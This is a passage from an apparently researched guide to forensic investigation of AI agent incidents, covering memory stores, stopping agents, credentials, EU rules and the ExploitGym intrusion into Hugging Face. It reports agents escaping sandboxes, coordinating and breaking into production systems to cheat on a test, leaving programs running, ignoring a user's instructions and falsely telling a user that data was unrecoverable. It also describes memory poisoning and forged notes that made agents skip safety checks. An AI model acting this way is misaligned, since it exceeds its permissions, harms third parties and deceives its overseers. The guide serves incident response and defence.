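Asking a second model for confirmation didn't solve the problem, because without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Replacing the labels with random codes, which might have discouraged guessing, reduced Luna's unsupported answers from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

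Restoring the table helped much more. Sonnet then gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21, although both still made some mistakes. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels answered every question correctly or correctly declined to answer. Investigators should use such a program for questions like these, or at least check a model's conclusions with one.

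The experiment was small and artificial. Its 64 cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. The researchers removed the tables on purpose, so the results don't show how often real systems lose them. A more careful model might decline to answer more often, but it couldn't recover a link that the evidence doesn't contain.

Yun and colleagues conclude that a session's identifier tables should be saved along with its tool calls, their results and order, the user's original request and the agent's explanations. OpenClaw's session index is one such table. It links each conversation to its transcript and can link a subagent to the agent that started it. Responders should therefore copy an agent's whole folder, including small index files that look unimportant. A readable export may leave out the IDs that connect one record to another, so it isn't a substitute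 for the folder.

Even with a complete table, a citation shows only which record the agent named, not that the record caused the action. If the harness never stored the table, the investigator's report should list the link as unknown, even if it seems obvious.

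## How does an agent's long-term memory change after an incident?

Long-term memory survives a shutdown, but its contents keep changing as the agent and its software add, merge and delete entries. A few days after an incident, the entry that misled the agent may have different wording or be gone. Recovering the earlier text depends mostly on whether the memory system keeps old versions, and for how long.

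### How entries change

Many memory systems update themselves after every session. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describe the cycle with two formulas, which in words are:

text retrieved for session t = search(memory after session t − 1, user's request)

memory after session t = update(memory after session t − 1, record of session t)

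If an agent does something harmful in session 12, it was using the memory left by session 11. The system updates that memory when session 12 ends, so even a copy made a minute later can differ from what the agent used.

Entries can change in several ways:

- New entries: the system adds facts from the latest session. In Amazon's AgentCore Memory, AWS does this in the background, so the memory can change after the agent has stopped.
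- Overwriting: many stores give each entry a key, and writing to an existing key replaces the old text.
- Merging: the system combines related entries. Mem0, a memory service for agents, offers an automatic clean-up that merges duplicates, drops stale or sensitive entries and rewrites vague ones.
- Expiry: the system deletes or hides entries after a set time. The conversation behind an entry may expire first, which leaves the entry without its source.
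- Re-indexing: a vector store finds text through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. When someone changes a document or switches to another embedding model, the software computes new embeddings and usually discards the old ones.
- Edits by the agent: an agent with plain-text memory can rewrite or delete any line with its ordinary file tools.

A note in plain-text memory can also stop affecting the agent while it is still on file. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw starts a new file of notes each day and instructs the agent to read the two most recent files when a session begins. Once two newer files existed, the agent would normally no longer read a false note from Monday at the start of a session, unless it had copied the note into `MEMORY.md`, which OpenClaw puts into the system prompt. Investigators therefore need to know which file contained the note on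 the day of the incident.

OpenClaw's optional vector index stores passages of text as well as embeddings. If someone has edited a memory file and OpenClaw hasn't re-indexed it yet, the index may still contain the older wording.

### What happens to outdated facts

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested how five memory systems handle a fact that is no longer true. They used nine scenarios, each with a revoked policy and its replacement. In some runs they wrote the change directly to the store, and in others they supplied ordinary text and left the system to detect the contradiction.

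| System | Old policy after a direct change | Scenarios in which the system itself marked the old policy as revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Kept and marked invalid | 4 of 9 |
| Zep | Direct change not possible | 6 of 9, but applications can't see the mark |
| Mem0 | Kept with an expiry date | 0 of 9 |
| LangMem | Deleted | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Deleted | 0 of 9 |

Memory systems don't always behave as documented. For example, the paper that introduced Mem0 describes deleting contradicted memories, but Shen and colleagues found that Mem0 kept them. Before drawing conclusions from a missing entry, investigators should test how the installed version behaves on a separate copy.

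An agent may have kept using an entry after it was marked invalid. After a direct change, Graphiti returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above the replacement. Mem0 did the same with its filter for expired entries switched off. In 43% of 1,620 trials across these two set-ups, agents took the unsafe action that the old policy allowed.

With the same data in Mem0, switching off the filter changed the outcome from safe to unsafe in 39 of 81 comparisons. Responders should save the search settings along with the entries, because the entries alone don't show what the agent would have received.

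### What deletion leaves behind

Deleted entries can often be recovered for a while. The table covers two vector databases, Qdrant (which customers can run themselves) and Pinecone (which is hosted), and three memory services. It draws on Qdrant's *Optimizer*, Pinecone's guide to data deletion, Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* and AWS's *DeleteMemoryRecord*. The 30-day figure for Anthropic comes from the website i-SCOOP.

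| Service | What deletion does | What the customer may still have | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | Marks the entry as deleted | The data in the database's own files | Until Qdrant rebuilds that part of the database |
| Pinecone | Marks the entry, then removes it within 90 days | Only backups made earlier | As long as the customer keeps them |
| Google Memory Bank | Removes the memory and adds an empty revision | Earlier revisions | Up to 48 hours |
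| Anthropic memory stores | Removes the memory and records the deletion | Earlier versions | 30 days; longer for recent versions |
| AWS AgentCore Memory | Removes the record permanently | Only copies saved elsewhere | As long as the customer keeps them |

The Qdrant database divides its entries into segments. With the settings in its example configuration, it removes deleted entries from a segment of at least 1,000 entries once more than 20% of them are marked as deleted. In a segment of 10,000, one deleted entry could stay until someone had deleted 2,000 more. But Qdrant also rebuilds segments to index them, merge them or apply new settings, and every rebuild removes deleted entries, so an engineer who changes the database's settings after an incident could erase evidence.

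Setting the number of optimisation threads to zero stops the rebuilds. Responders have to change this setting on the existing collection of entries, because the defaults in Qdrant's configuration file apply only to new collections.

Google's Memory Bank keeps revisions for 365 days unless the customer has disabled them or chosen another period. Deleting a memory cuts this to 48 hours, and Memory Bank can delete a memory automatically when newer information contradicts it. If a user tells the agent on Friday evening that an instruction was false, and Memory Bank deletes the instruction in response, its revisions will be inaccessible before Monday morning.

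Pinecone keeps deleted data for up to 90 days, but customers can't read it. A responder should ask Pinecone the same day to preserve the data, although Pinecone may not agree. Pinecone's audit log covers user and API events for 90 days, but an event can take two hours to appear.

Anthropic keeps a more detailed history. Its *Memory Versions* lists a field for who made each change, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that links each memory to an agent and session. But versions are guaranteed to last for the retention period only if nobody deletes the whole store. Redacting a version also empties its text, file path and checksum, according to *Versions de mémoire* in Anthropic's API reference. Responders should export the history before anyone cleans sensitive data out of it.

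AgentCore customers can arrange beforehand for AWS to send the full content of memory records to a separate data stream. This can preserve the text of a record that someone later deletes.

### What an embedding preserves

Sometimes the text is gone but its embedding remains. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts in ChromaDB, another vector database, and deleted 500 of them. Ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted entries, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file.

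They then used a program called Vec2Text to turn embeddings back into text. It generates a candidate text, compares its embedding with the stored one, and revises the text over several rounds. From deleted biographies of 98 living people, it recovered 46.4% of place names, 25.5% of personal names and 6.2% of organisations. In a harder test on 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the store, the researchers recovered identifying details from nine.

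The results depended heavily on the kind of text. Vec2Text recovered almost nothing from intensive-care notes full of physicians' shorthand. Even when it recovers more, an investigator shouldn't quote its output as what the agent read, because a wrong name in a fluent sentence looks as plausible as the correct one.

It's easier to check a text that investigators already suspect. They can compute its embedding, a, with the same model and compare it with the stored embedding, b:

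similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A result very close to 1 suggests that the two texts were identical or nearly identical, but even payment instructions that differ by one digit may have almost identical embeddings.

### A false instruction from Monday to Friday

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers:

- Monday, 10:00: the agent reads an email falsely claiming that Harbour Supplies has a new bank account. After the session, the memory system stores entry 17: "Pay Harbour Supplies at the account ending 4471."
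- Wednesday, 15:00: an invoice from Harbour Supplies arrives. The harness searches the memory and adds entry 17 to the context, and the agent pays £18,000 into the false account.
- Thursday, 02:00: the memory system merges entry 17 with an older entry about the supplier. It saves the result as entry 31 and deletes both originals.
- Friday, 09:00: Harbour Supplies asks where its money is, and a responder takes a snapshot.

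The snapshot proves that entry 31, including the false account number, was in the store on Friday morning. If the creation time is reliable, the system wrote entry 31 on Thursday, so the agent can't have used it on Wednesday.

The snapshot doesn't prove that the account number was in memory before the payment. The agent could have taken it from a forged invoice on Wednesday, and the memory system could have stored it afterwards. To rule this out, the investigator needs records from before the merge:

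| Field or record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Entry ID and earlier versions | Entry 17 and its exact wording on Wednesday |
| Source | The email that contained the instruction |
| Time written, agent and session | The entry existed two days before the payment |
| IDs of merged entries | Entry 31 came from entry 17 and an older entry |
| Time retrieved, search text and results | The harness fetched entry 17 on Wednesday at 15:00 |
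| Assembled context | Entry 17 reached the model |

Some services keep several of these by default. For each change, Mem0's history includes the conversation behind it, the old and new text, and the time. Memory Bank's revisions keep the text extracted from the source separate from the merged result. If Memory Bank had deleted entry 17 during Thursday's merge, the entry's revisions would be available until 02:00 on Saturday, 17 hours after the snapshot.

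The system has to record the source when it writes the entry, because the wording may not reveal it later. Louck (2026) points out in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that an agent can rewrite an untrusted page in its own words, and the note then looks like the agent's own harmless memory. AgentCore used to rely on a model to infer such details. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026), applications can now attach values that pass through extraction and merging unchanged. A source label from the application is better evidence than one a model inferred.

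### Whether the agent used the entry

Retrieval may leave no record. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) found that this depends on what starts the search. If the model calls a memory-search tool, the tool-call log records the search. If the harness runs the search itself and inserts the results, as in the Harbour Supplies case, the search does not appear in that log.

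In one set of Leong's experiments with GPT-4.1, all 80 successful attacks left a retrieval record when the agent had to use a tool to retrieve the text, but none of the 141 successful attacks did when the harness inserted it. The trials came from only a few distinct set-ups, but the result follows almost directly from how the two designs work. Operators can record the missing retrievals by logging the harness's searches as separate events, which existing logging standards support.

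A retrieval record doesn't prove that the entry caused the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that influences an action and information that justifies it. A false memory can influence an action without justifying it, but it can also be in the context and have no effect. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna and ordinary attack texts. With four of the systems, agents followed a planted instruction in about a quarter of the later tasks in which it was retrieved. With Mem0, the figure was 14%.

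Finding a planted instruction in the memory store doesn't prove that the agent retrieved it. In one of Yang and colleagues' banking runs, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but the search returned related facts without it.

False instructions can also spread to new entries. After Wednesday's payment, the memory system might store "Paid Harbour Supplies at the account ending 4471", which would make the account look established. An investigator who found only this entry could mistake it for the origin of the attack. Yang and colleagues compared snapshots from before and after the first write to tell original entries from later ones. With the memory system A-MEM, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved the planted instruction got it at least partly from later entries.

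Memory can also contain false claims about the agent's own actions, such as "Confirmed the new account by phone". In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested forged notes claiming that a safety check had already taken place. Carefully worded forgeries led GPT-4o to skip the check in 98% of trials. Signing each entry wouldn't solve the problem, since a signature can prove which program wrote an entry but not that the entry is true. Rahman and Kim instead propose a tamper-evident log of completed actions that only the software carrying them out can write to. Without such a log, investigators should check such claims against phone records or other outside evidence.

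### Taking a consistent copy

In a consistent copy, every part of the memory comes from the same moment. For a system that the company runs itself, a responder can proceed as follows:

1. Block all writes to the memory, including those from background jobs. An idle agent isn't enough, because a nightly merge can still run.
2. Record the search settings and the exact name of the embedding model.
3. Copy the text files, vector index and version history together, preferably with a snapshot of the whole disk, so that the index matches the files.
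4. Export any retrieval logs from other systems, then calculate a checksum for every copy.

Qdrant's *Snapshots* explains that a database spread over several machines needs a separate snapshot from each. By default, Qdrant saves each snapshot on the machine's own disk, where it could overwrite traces of deleted files, so sending snapshots to outside storage is safer. A responder looking for deleted entries should copy the raw disk before taking a snapshot.

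Changes to a hosted database can take a short time to appear. On Pinecone's forum, shobrookj reported that deleted entries stayed visible for several seconds, and a reply explained that new and changed records can also be delayed. The export may therefore mix older and newer data if the responder can't block writes. If there is a recent Pinecone backup, the responder can create a separate index from it and leave the live one alone.

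Investigators should search a restored copy, not the original. Qdrant's default restore setting gives existing data priority over the snapshot, so restoring to a new collection leaves it empty. An investigator unaware of this could conclude that the agent had no memories. Setting the priority to "snapshot" prevents this.

Questioning a resumed agent can change its memory as well as its transcript, because the memory system may store a summary of the conversation afterwards. If the investigator quotes the false instruction, the system may add an entry dated Friday that repeats it. If the investigator explains that the instruction was false, the system may rewrite or delete the original entry. Even a search that adds no text would replace Wednesday's retrieval time with Friday's if the store keeps only the latest one.

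Repeating Wednesday's search on a restored copy is safer, but the search returns only the closest matches, so the result may differ if the other entries in the store have changed. Yang and colleagues filled memories with about 50 harmless conversations before planting an instruction. The memory system Letta then retrieved the instruction in 8% of later tasks, compared with 56% when its memory started empty. To test what the harness would have found on Wednesday, investigators need the whole store as it was that day, not just entry 17.

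## How can an agent be stopped without destroying evidence?

It is usually best to revoke the agent's access to outside accounts and then freeze its process, so that it can do little further harm and its memory stays intact. Killing the process is more final, but it erases the harness's memory, which may hold the only readable copy of the assembled context. If people are in danger or the agent is destroying something irreplaceable, responders should accept that loss and use whatever stops it fastest.

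### Four ways to stop an agent

AI Investigations lists four measures and advises responders to use the gentlest one that stops the harm. The last column of the table adds drawbacks that follow from how agents work.

| Measure | What it stops | What it preserves | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access at each service | Actions through those accounts | The process, its memory and its files | Details of the access; older context, if the agent keeps retrying |
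| Disconnect the network | Contact between the machine and the outside world | Local memory and files | Open connections; the link to a hosted sandbox |
| Suspend the process | Whatever that process was doing | Its memory, frozen | Connections and sandboxes that time out |
| Kill the process or cut the power | The process, or everything on the machine | Files on disk | Memory and anything stored only there |

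### Revoking access

The responder revokes the agent's permissions at the mail service, the cloud provider, the bank and anywhere else it can act. The services enforce the change, so it works even if the agent ignores its user's instructions, as Summer Yue's agent did.

Revoking an agent's token may not stop the agent instantly. Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account through tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how a service can ask the server that issued a token whether it is still active. The service may save the answer to reduce requests, and it can keep accepting a revoked token until it asks again. Responders should watch the service's activity log until the agent's actions stop.

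The agent keeps running, but its next actions fail. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcript marks failed tool calls as errors and records the time, so the failures can show what the agent was trying to do next. But every failure also adds text to the context, so an agent that retries hundreds of times could trigger compaction and lose the older messages that responders most want.

The agent might also find another way in. If the mail service rejects its token, an agent that controls a browser may still be able to open the same mailbox in a window where the owner is logged in. It's safest to revoke all of the agent's access at about the same time and suspend the process soon afterwards.

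Revoking the agent's model provider key stops the agent from getting new model output, which avoids most of these problems. However, other agents may use the same key, and some harnesses switch to a second provider if the first one fails. Responders may also need a key to download files from a hosted sandbox, so they should create a separate one before revoking the agent's.

### Disconnecting the network

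Unplugging a machine from the network is quick, and it stops the agent from using remote accounts that nobody remembered to revoke. If a provider runs the model, the harness can't get another reply. It will probably retry a few times and then report an error or end the task, and ending the task may clear its queue or delete temporary files. If the model runs on the same machine, the agent can no longer send email, but it can keep working and delete local files.

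Disconnecting a machine from the network breaks its open connections, so responders should list them first. Disconnecting it doesn't stop programs already running in a hosted sandbox. Those programs continue with any credentials they hold, and responders need another machine to reach them.

Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a system from the network can trigger a program that wipes evidence. An ordinary agent is unlikely to have such a program, but the risk is greater if the agent may have installed a malicious package or an intruder may have been controlling it. In those cases, if the agent runs in a virtual machine, it would be safer to pause the whole machine before disconnecting it, because a paused program can't react to losing the network. AI Investigations lists disconnection before suspension, so responders who suspect malicious software should consider reversing that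 order.

### Suspending the process

On Linux, the command `kill -STOP`, followed by the process's number, freezes a process without ending it. Its memory stays as it was, and a responder can copy it with a tool such as `gcore`. AI Investigations recommends this because it gives responders time to decide calmly what to do next. But the rest of the world doesn't stop:

- Other processes: the command freezes only the process it names. If the harness has started a script that deletes files, the script keeps running until someone freezes it too.
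- Connections: the service at the other end may give up and close the connection. A reply that the model was still writing may never reach the harness.
- Hosted sandboxes: an idle sandbox can expire while the harness is frozen, in some cases within minutes.
- Health checks: many platforms regularly check that a program is responding and restart it if it isn't. Where someone has set up such a check in Kubernetes, the default is to restart the container after three failures, ten seconds apart. The restart destroys the memory that the responder was trying to save.

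Responders should turn off health checks before freezing the harness, and use another program to keep the sandbox alive. Pausing a whole container or virtual machine also freezes any scripts inside it, but not scripts running elsewhere.

When a paused process resumes, scheduled jobs that came due during the pause may start immediately, and the harness may repeat requests whose connections closed. If one of those requests was a payment that had already gone through, the agent could pay twice. Responders who skipped the revocation step should complete it before resuming anything.

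### Killing the process

This is justified when nothing gentler would work in time. AI Investigations advises responders to photograph the screen first if they can, then record the exact time and who made the decision.

An ordinary request to stop the agent's process lets the harness save its last records, but also lets it delete its temporary files. A forced kill prevents both. If the agent is set to restart automatically, it may be running again within seconds, and the restart can delete old logs as well as resume the harm. If they have time, responders should turn off automatic restarts before stopping the agent.

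Stopping the agent may not end the incident. AI Investigations tells responders to look for anything the agent left running, including scheduled tasks, subagents, cloud programs, new accounts and webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another). An access key the agent created for itself may still work after the responder has revoked the original. In OpenClaw, the file `cron/jobs.json` lists scheduled jobs, and responders should copy the file before disabling the jobs.

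### When to revoke at once

AI Investigations ranks danger to people first, then irreversible loss of data, then money, then reputation. If it is safe to wait, the project suggests watching a harmful agent for 60 seconds before intervening, because its behaviour is evidence. That could be worthwhile if the agent is doing something slow or easy to undo.

Suppose an agent is emailing confidential records to 30 customers a minute. It would send 10 more emails in the 20 seconds needed to screenshot its permissions, and 150 more in the five minutes needed to copy the harness's memory. The responder should revoke the agent's mail access immediately and collect what remains afterwards. The mail service's logs will probably contain much of what the screenshot would have shown.

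Responders should also revoke the agent's credentials immediately if someone may have stolen them, because freezing the agent doesn't prevent a thief from using a copy of its token on another computer.

### What credentials show

Cached credentials can help show which accounts an agent could reach and in whose name it acted. The table lists the main ones Gruber and Hilgert found in OpenClaw's folder. The last column describes how such credentials generally work.

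| Credential | Where OpenClaw kept it | What it can show | When it usually stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| API keys for model providers | `auth-profiles.json`, in each agent's folder | The provider account that the agent used | Often only when someone revokes it |
| OAuth tokens for model providers | The same file | The account and the permissions granted | At expiry or on revocation |
| Telegram bot token | `openclaw.json` | The bot that sent the agent's messages | When someone replaces it |
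| WhatsApp credentials | `credentials/whatsapp/default/` | The linked WhatsApp account | When someone unlinks the device |
| Keys for companion devices | `devices/` and `identity/` | The phones and computers paired with the agent | When someone removes the pairing |

Other credentials may be elsewhere on the machine, such as in a browser's saved logins, in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) or in the sandbox. Gruber and Hilgert also found that `TOOLS.md`, one of the agent's instruction files, can name remote machines that the agent connects to. Responders can use these names to find access that nobody had listed.

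OAuth access tokens are often short-lived. Richer's example token lasts 100 minutes and the example in IBM's *OAuth introspection* lasts an hour, but each service sets its own limits. A program can often get a new access token with a refresh token, a second credential that usually lasts much longer. The token on disk may therefore be newer than the one the agent used during the incident. An older token may still be in the harness's memory, and old bot tokens may be in OpenClaw's configuration backups.

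A credential proves only what the agent could have done. If an agent's token allowed it to read and delete email, investigators still need the transcript or the mail service's log to show that it deleted any.

Shared credentials make it harder to tell who took an action. Suppose three agents and an employee all use one mail token, and the service logs the deletion of 300 messages with that token at 18:02. The log doesn't show which of the four deleted them. Investigators could look for a matching tool call in each agent's transcript, but they still couldn't settle the question if a transcript were missing or altered, or if the employee denied deleting the messages.

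A Telegram bot has its own account, so its messages can be told apart from its owner's. OpenClaw, however, connects to WhatsApp as another device on an existing account. If that account is the owner's, the agent's messages appear under the owner's name.

### What to record before revoking access

A service may show much less about a permission once someone has revoked it. If there is time, responders should record:

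- the credential's name or ID, and the service that issued it
- the account it belongs to, the program it was issued to and the person who authorised it
- its scope, meaning the list of actions it permits
- when the service issued it, when it expires and when someone last used it
- any active sessions, with their devices, network addresses and login times
- the time of the revocation in UTC, and who carried it out

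None of this requires recording the secret itself. A usable key in a case file could give everyone who reads the file access to the account. The last four characters are usually enough to tell two keys apart. For a long random key, responders can also record its hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the key. An investigator who later finds a key in a memory copy can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. Hashing doesn't protect a short password, because someone could hash likely passwords until one matched.

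Full copies of memory and of the agent's folder will contain secrets, and removing them would alter the evidence. Brezinski and Killalea recommend extremely restricted access to archived evidence and a way to detect unauthorized access. Investigators can keep the original copies under those conditions and make a redacted version for the case file. They should eventually revoke every credential in the copies, including those unrelated to the incident.

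### What a server discloses about an inactive token

For OAuth tokens, the server that issued the token could supply much of the list above. In the procedure Richer describes, a service sends the server a token, and the server replies with the token's status. If the token is active, the reply may also include its scope, its ID, when it was issued, when it expires, the program that requested it and the person who authorised it. The server can give different services different amounts of information. It must also restrict who can ask, so a responder will usually need help from the service's administrators.

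If the token is inactive, the server must say so, and under the standard it should not add anything else, even the reason. This limits what an outsider can learn about the server. It also means that after a token expires or is revoked, this procedure will probably no longer reveal what the token permitted.

An "inactive" reply is also ambiguous, because a server gives the same answer whether the token has expired, was revoked, never existed, or is one the service isn't allowed to ask about. To confirm a revocation, a responder should have the same service check the token before and after. If the answer changes from active to inactive within a minute, and the token wasn't due to expire, the revocation almost certainly worked.

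Richer's standard covers only this kind of reply. The server may still have internal records of the token, and the service may have an audit log showing when it issued the token and how the agent used it. Responders who had to revoke access in a hurry should ask the administrators for both.

### Why not ask the agent what happened?

AI Investigations advises against asking the agent, in the first hours after an incident, why it did what it did. It does allow responders to tell the agent to stop, once and on the record, while they use a more reliable method, and whether the agent obeys is also evidence.

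Asking the agent why it acted adds to the context. The model answers by writing an explanation that fits whatever is now in the context, not by looking up a stored record of its reasons. If compaction has removed an instruction, the agent may falsely reply that the user never gave that instruction.

An agent's explanation can also cause harm if people believe it. In an incident involving Replit's coding agent, the agent wrongly told its user that the deleted data could not be restored. AI Investigations therefore recommends treating everything an agent writes as evidence to examine, never as a reliable account of what happened.

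The reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than its answer to a question asked afterward, because the question couldn't have influenced that reasoning. The available reasoning may be incomplete because many providers release only a summary, though Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative.

Questioning a live agent that still has its tools may prompt it to start investigating on its own, opening files, rerunning commands or trying to repair the damage. A repair could overwrite deleted files that investigators might otherwise have recovered.

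Once the evidence is safe, investigators can question a restored copy of the agent that can reach the model but nothing else. They should ask neutral questions, save every answer and restart from the same snapshot each time, since a model may answer the same question differently. Differing answers are a warning sign, but even identical ones could all repeat the same mistake, so the answers are most useful as leads. If the agent claims that it deleted the files because of instructions on a web page, investigators can look for that page in the transcript.

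### The EU's rule against altering the system

AI Investigations tells responders not to patch, update or tidy up the system. This is good practice, because an update or clean-up can delete evidence. The paper cites Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which it says prohibits changes that affect later evaluation of the causes. It describes the law too broadly, and the dates it gives are out of date because of a later amendment.

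The rule applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name. A provider must investigate a serious incident without delay and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first, though the text doesn't mention needing their permission. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the draft guidance similarly, as a ban on such changes "without informing the authorities".

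AI Investigations published its advice in June 2026 and gave 2 August 2026 as the date when Article 73 would start to apply. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that the amendment left both the wording of the rule and the August date in place. But it postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk:

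| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| Article 73, including the rule on alteration | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as education and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in certain products already under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the rule is formally in effect but probably binds almost nobody, because the classification it depends on doesn't apply yet. The September 2026 version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives only the August date, which could mislead a responder who checks only that page. Many systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

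The reporting deadlines will have practical effect once the rule does. A provider will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These are maximums, and the provider can submit an incomplete first report if necessary. Under the amended Act, some reports go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. When supervising such systems, the AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents.

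The rule probably allows emergency containment, because it restricts investigations that alter the system, and revoking a mail token to stop an agent from sending confidential files is not an investigation. Editing the agent's instructions to see whether the problem disappears is much closer to what the rule covers. A provider that wants to try this before contacting the authorities should work on a copy and leave the original unchanged.

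## What evidence was missing in investigated incidents?

The best-documented incident so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Most of the evidence that outside investigators lacked still existed, but OpenAI hadn't yet collected it for them, had put it outside the scope of their work, or didn't want it published. The records known to be lost cover a few per cent of the agents' activity. In two smaller cases, a deleted mailbox and a deleted database, too little information is public to tell whether the missing evidence was lost.

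### How the intrusion unfolded

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, and some of them discovered that they could use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test.

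OpenAI published a technical report in August with these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the agents' message board; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes Artifactory offline and preserves its storage |
| July 6–7 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online and resumes the tests |
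| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Responders had therefore seen the first message board three weeks before the alert that stopped the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand its significance in early July. Similarly, several security tools raised signals during the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's findings by the IT company noze.

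The two companies connected their investigations through stolen credentials. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI was removing the agents' files from the account at the time. If it had deleted them without keeping copies, connecting the investigations would have been harder.

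### What each party held

Hugging Face had a record of the agents' actions, but not of their instructions or reasoning. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that, while stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs and matched them with its own. The retrieved logs came from a hacked sandbox, run by another company's customer, where the agents had launched their attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13, but the agents may have taken more because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs.

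Investigators couldn't always read the logs they had. The agents had encrypted much of their traffic, and noze reports that an ordinary search found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had exposed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company sent the logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own machines, and at that point it still didn't know which model had attacked it.

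The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They could ask OpenAI for more data but couldn't search its systems themselves.

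Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's review of the agents' reasoning led to a different account. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these classifications closely and considers the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI had the same transcripts and still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

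### Why the investigators needed more transcripts

The largest gap in METR's evidence came from how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, and found about 80 transcripts. It found about 200 more when METR asked for a broader set.

| Time at OpenAI | Transcripts available | Share of relevant activity they contained |
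|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

METR discovered that transcripts were missing when it took 100 random messages from the message board, picked out the 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It found transcripts for three. OpenAI later found transcripts for six of the 15, and estimated from a larger check that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

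OpenAI used a simpler search for the last visit, looking for any ExploitGym transcript from the main period that mentioned the message board's location. METR repeated its test with 100 new messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. It matched six more to an agent but not to an action, and failed to trace one.

The extra transcripts filled gaps and corrected mistakes. METR had thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, referred to a project stage, but it turned out to be part of an agent's name.

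None of this evidence had decayed. METR asked for a broader set of data on August 3, but OpenAI chose to proceed without it because assembling it would take too long. An investigator who stopped at the narrower set could easily have mistaken the missing 70% for lost data.

### What was lost, and what may have been

Some evidence was actually lost because the agents' containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript. METR estimates that 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board was lost this way. A reset also erased the agent's memory of that period, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it didn't remember sending. Agents' posts on the message board remained, so the board was a more durable record of those periods than the transcript.

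Many transcripts also seem to end too early, and METR doesn't know why. In one case, a program that an agent had started was still posting messages roughly three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. The agent may have been running all that time without a surviving record, or it may have finished and left the program running.

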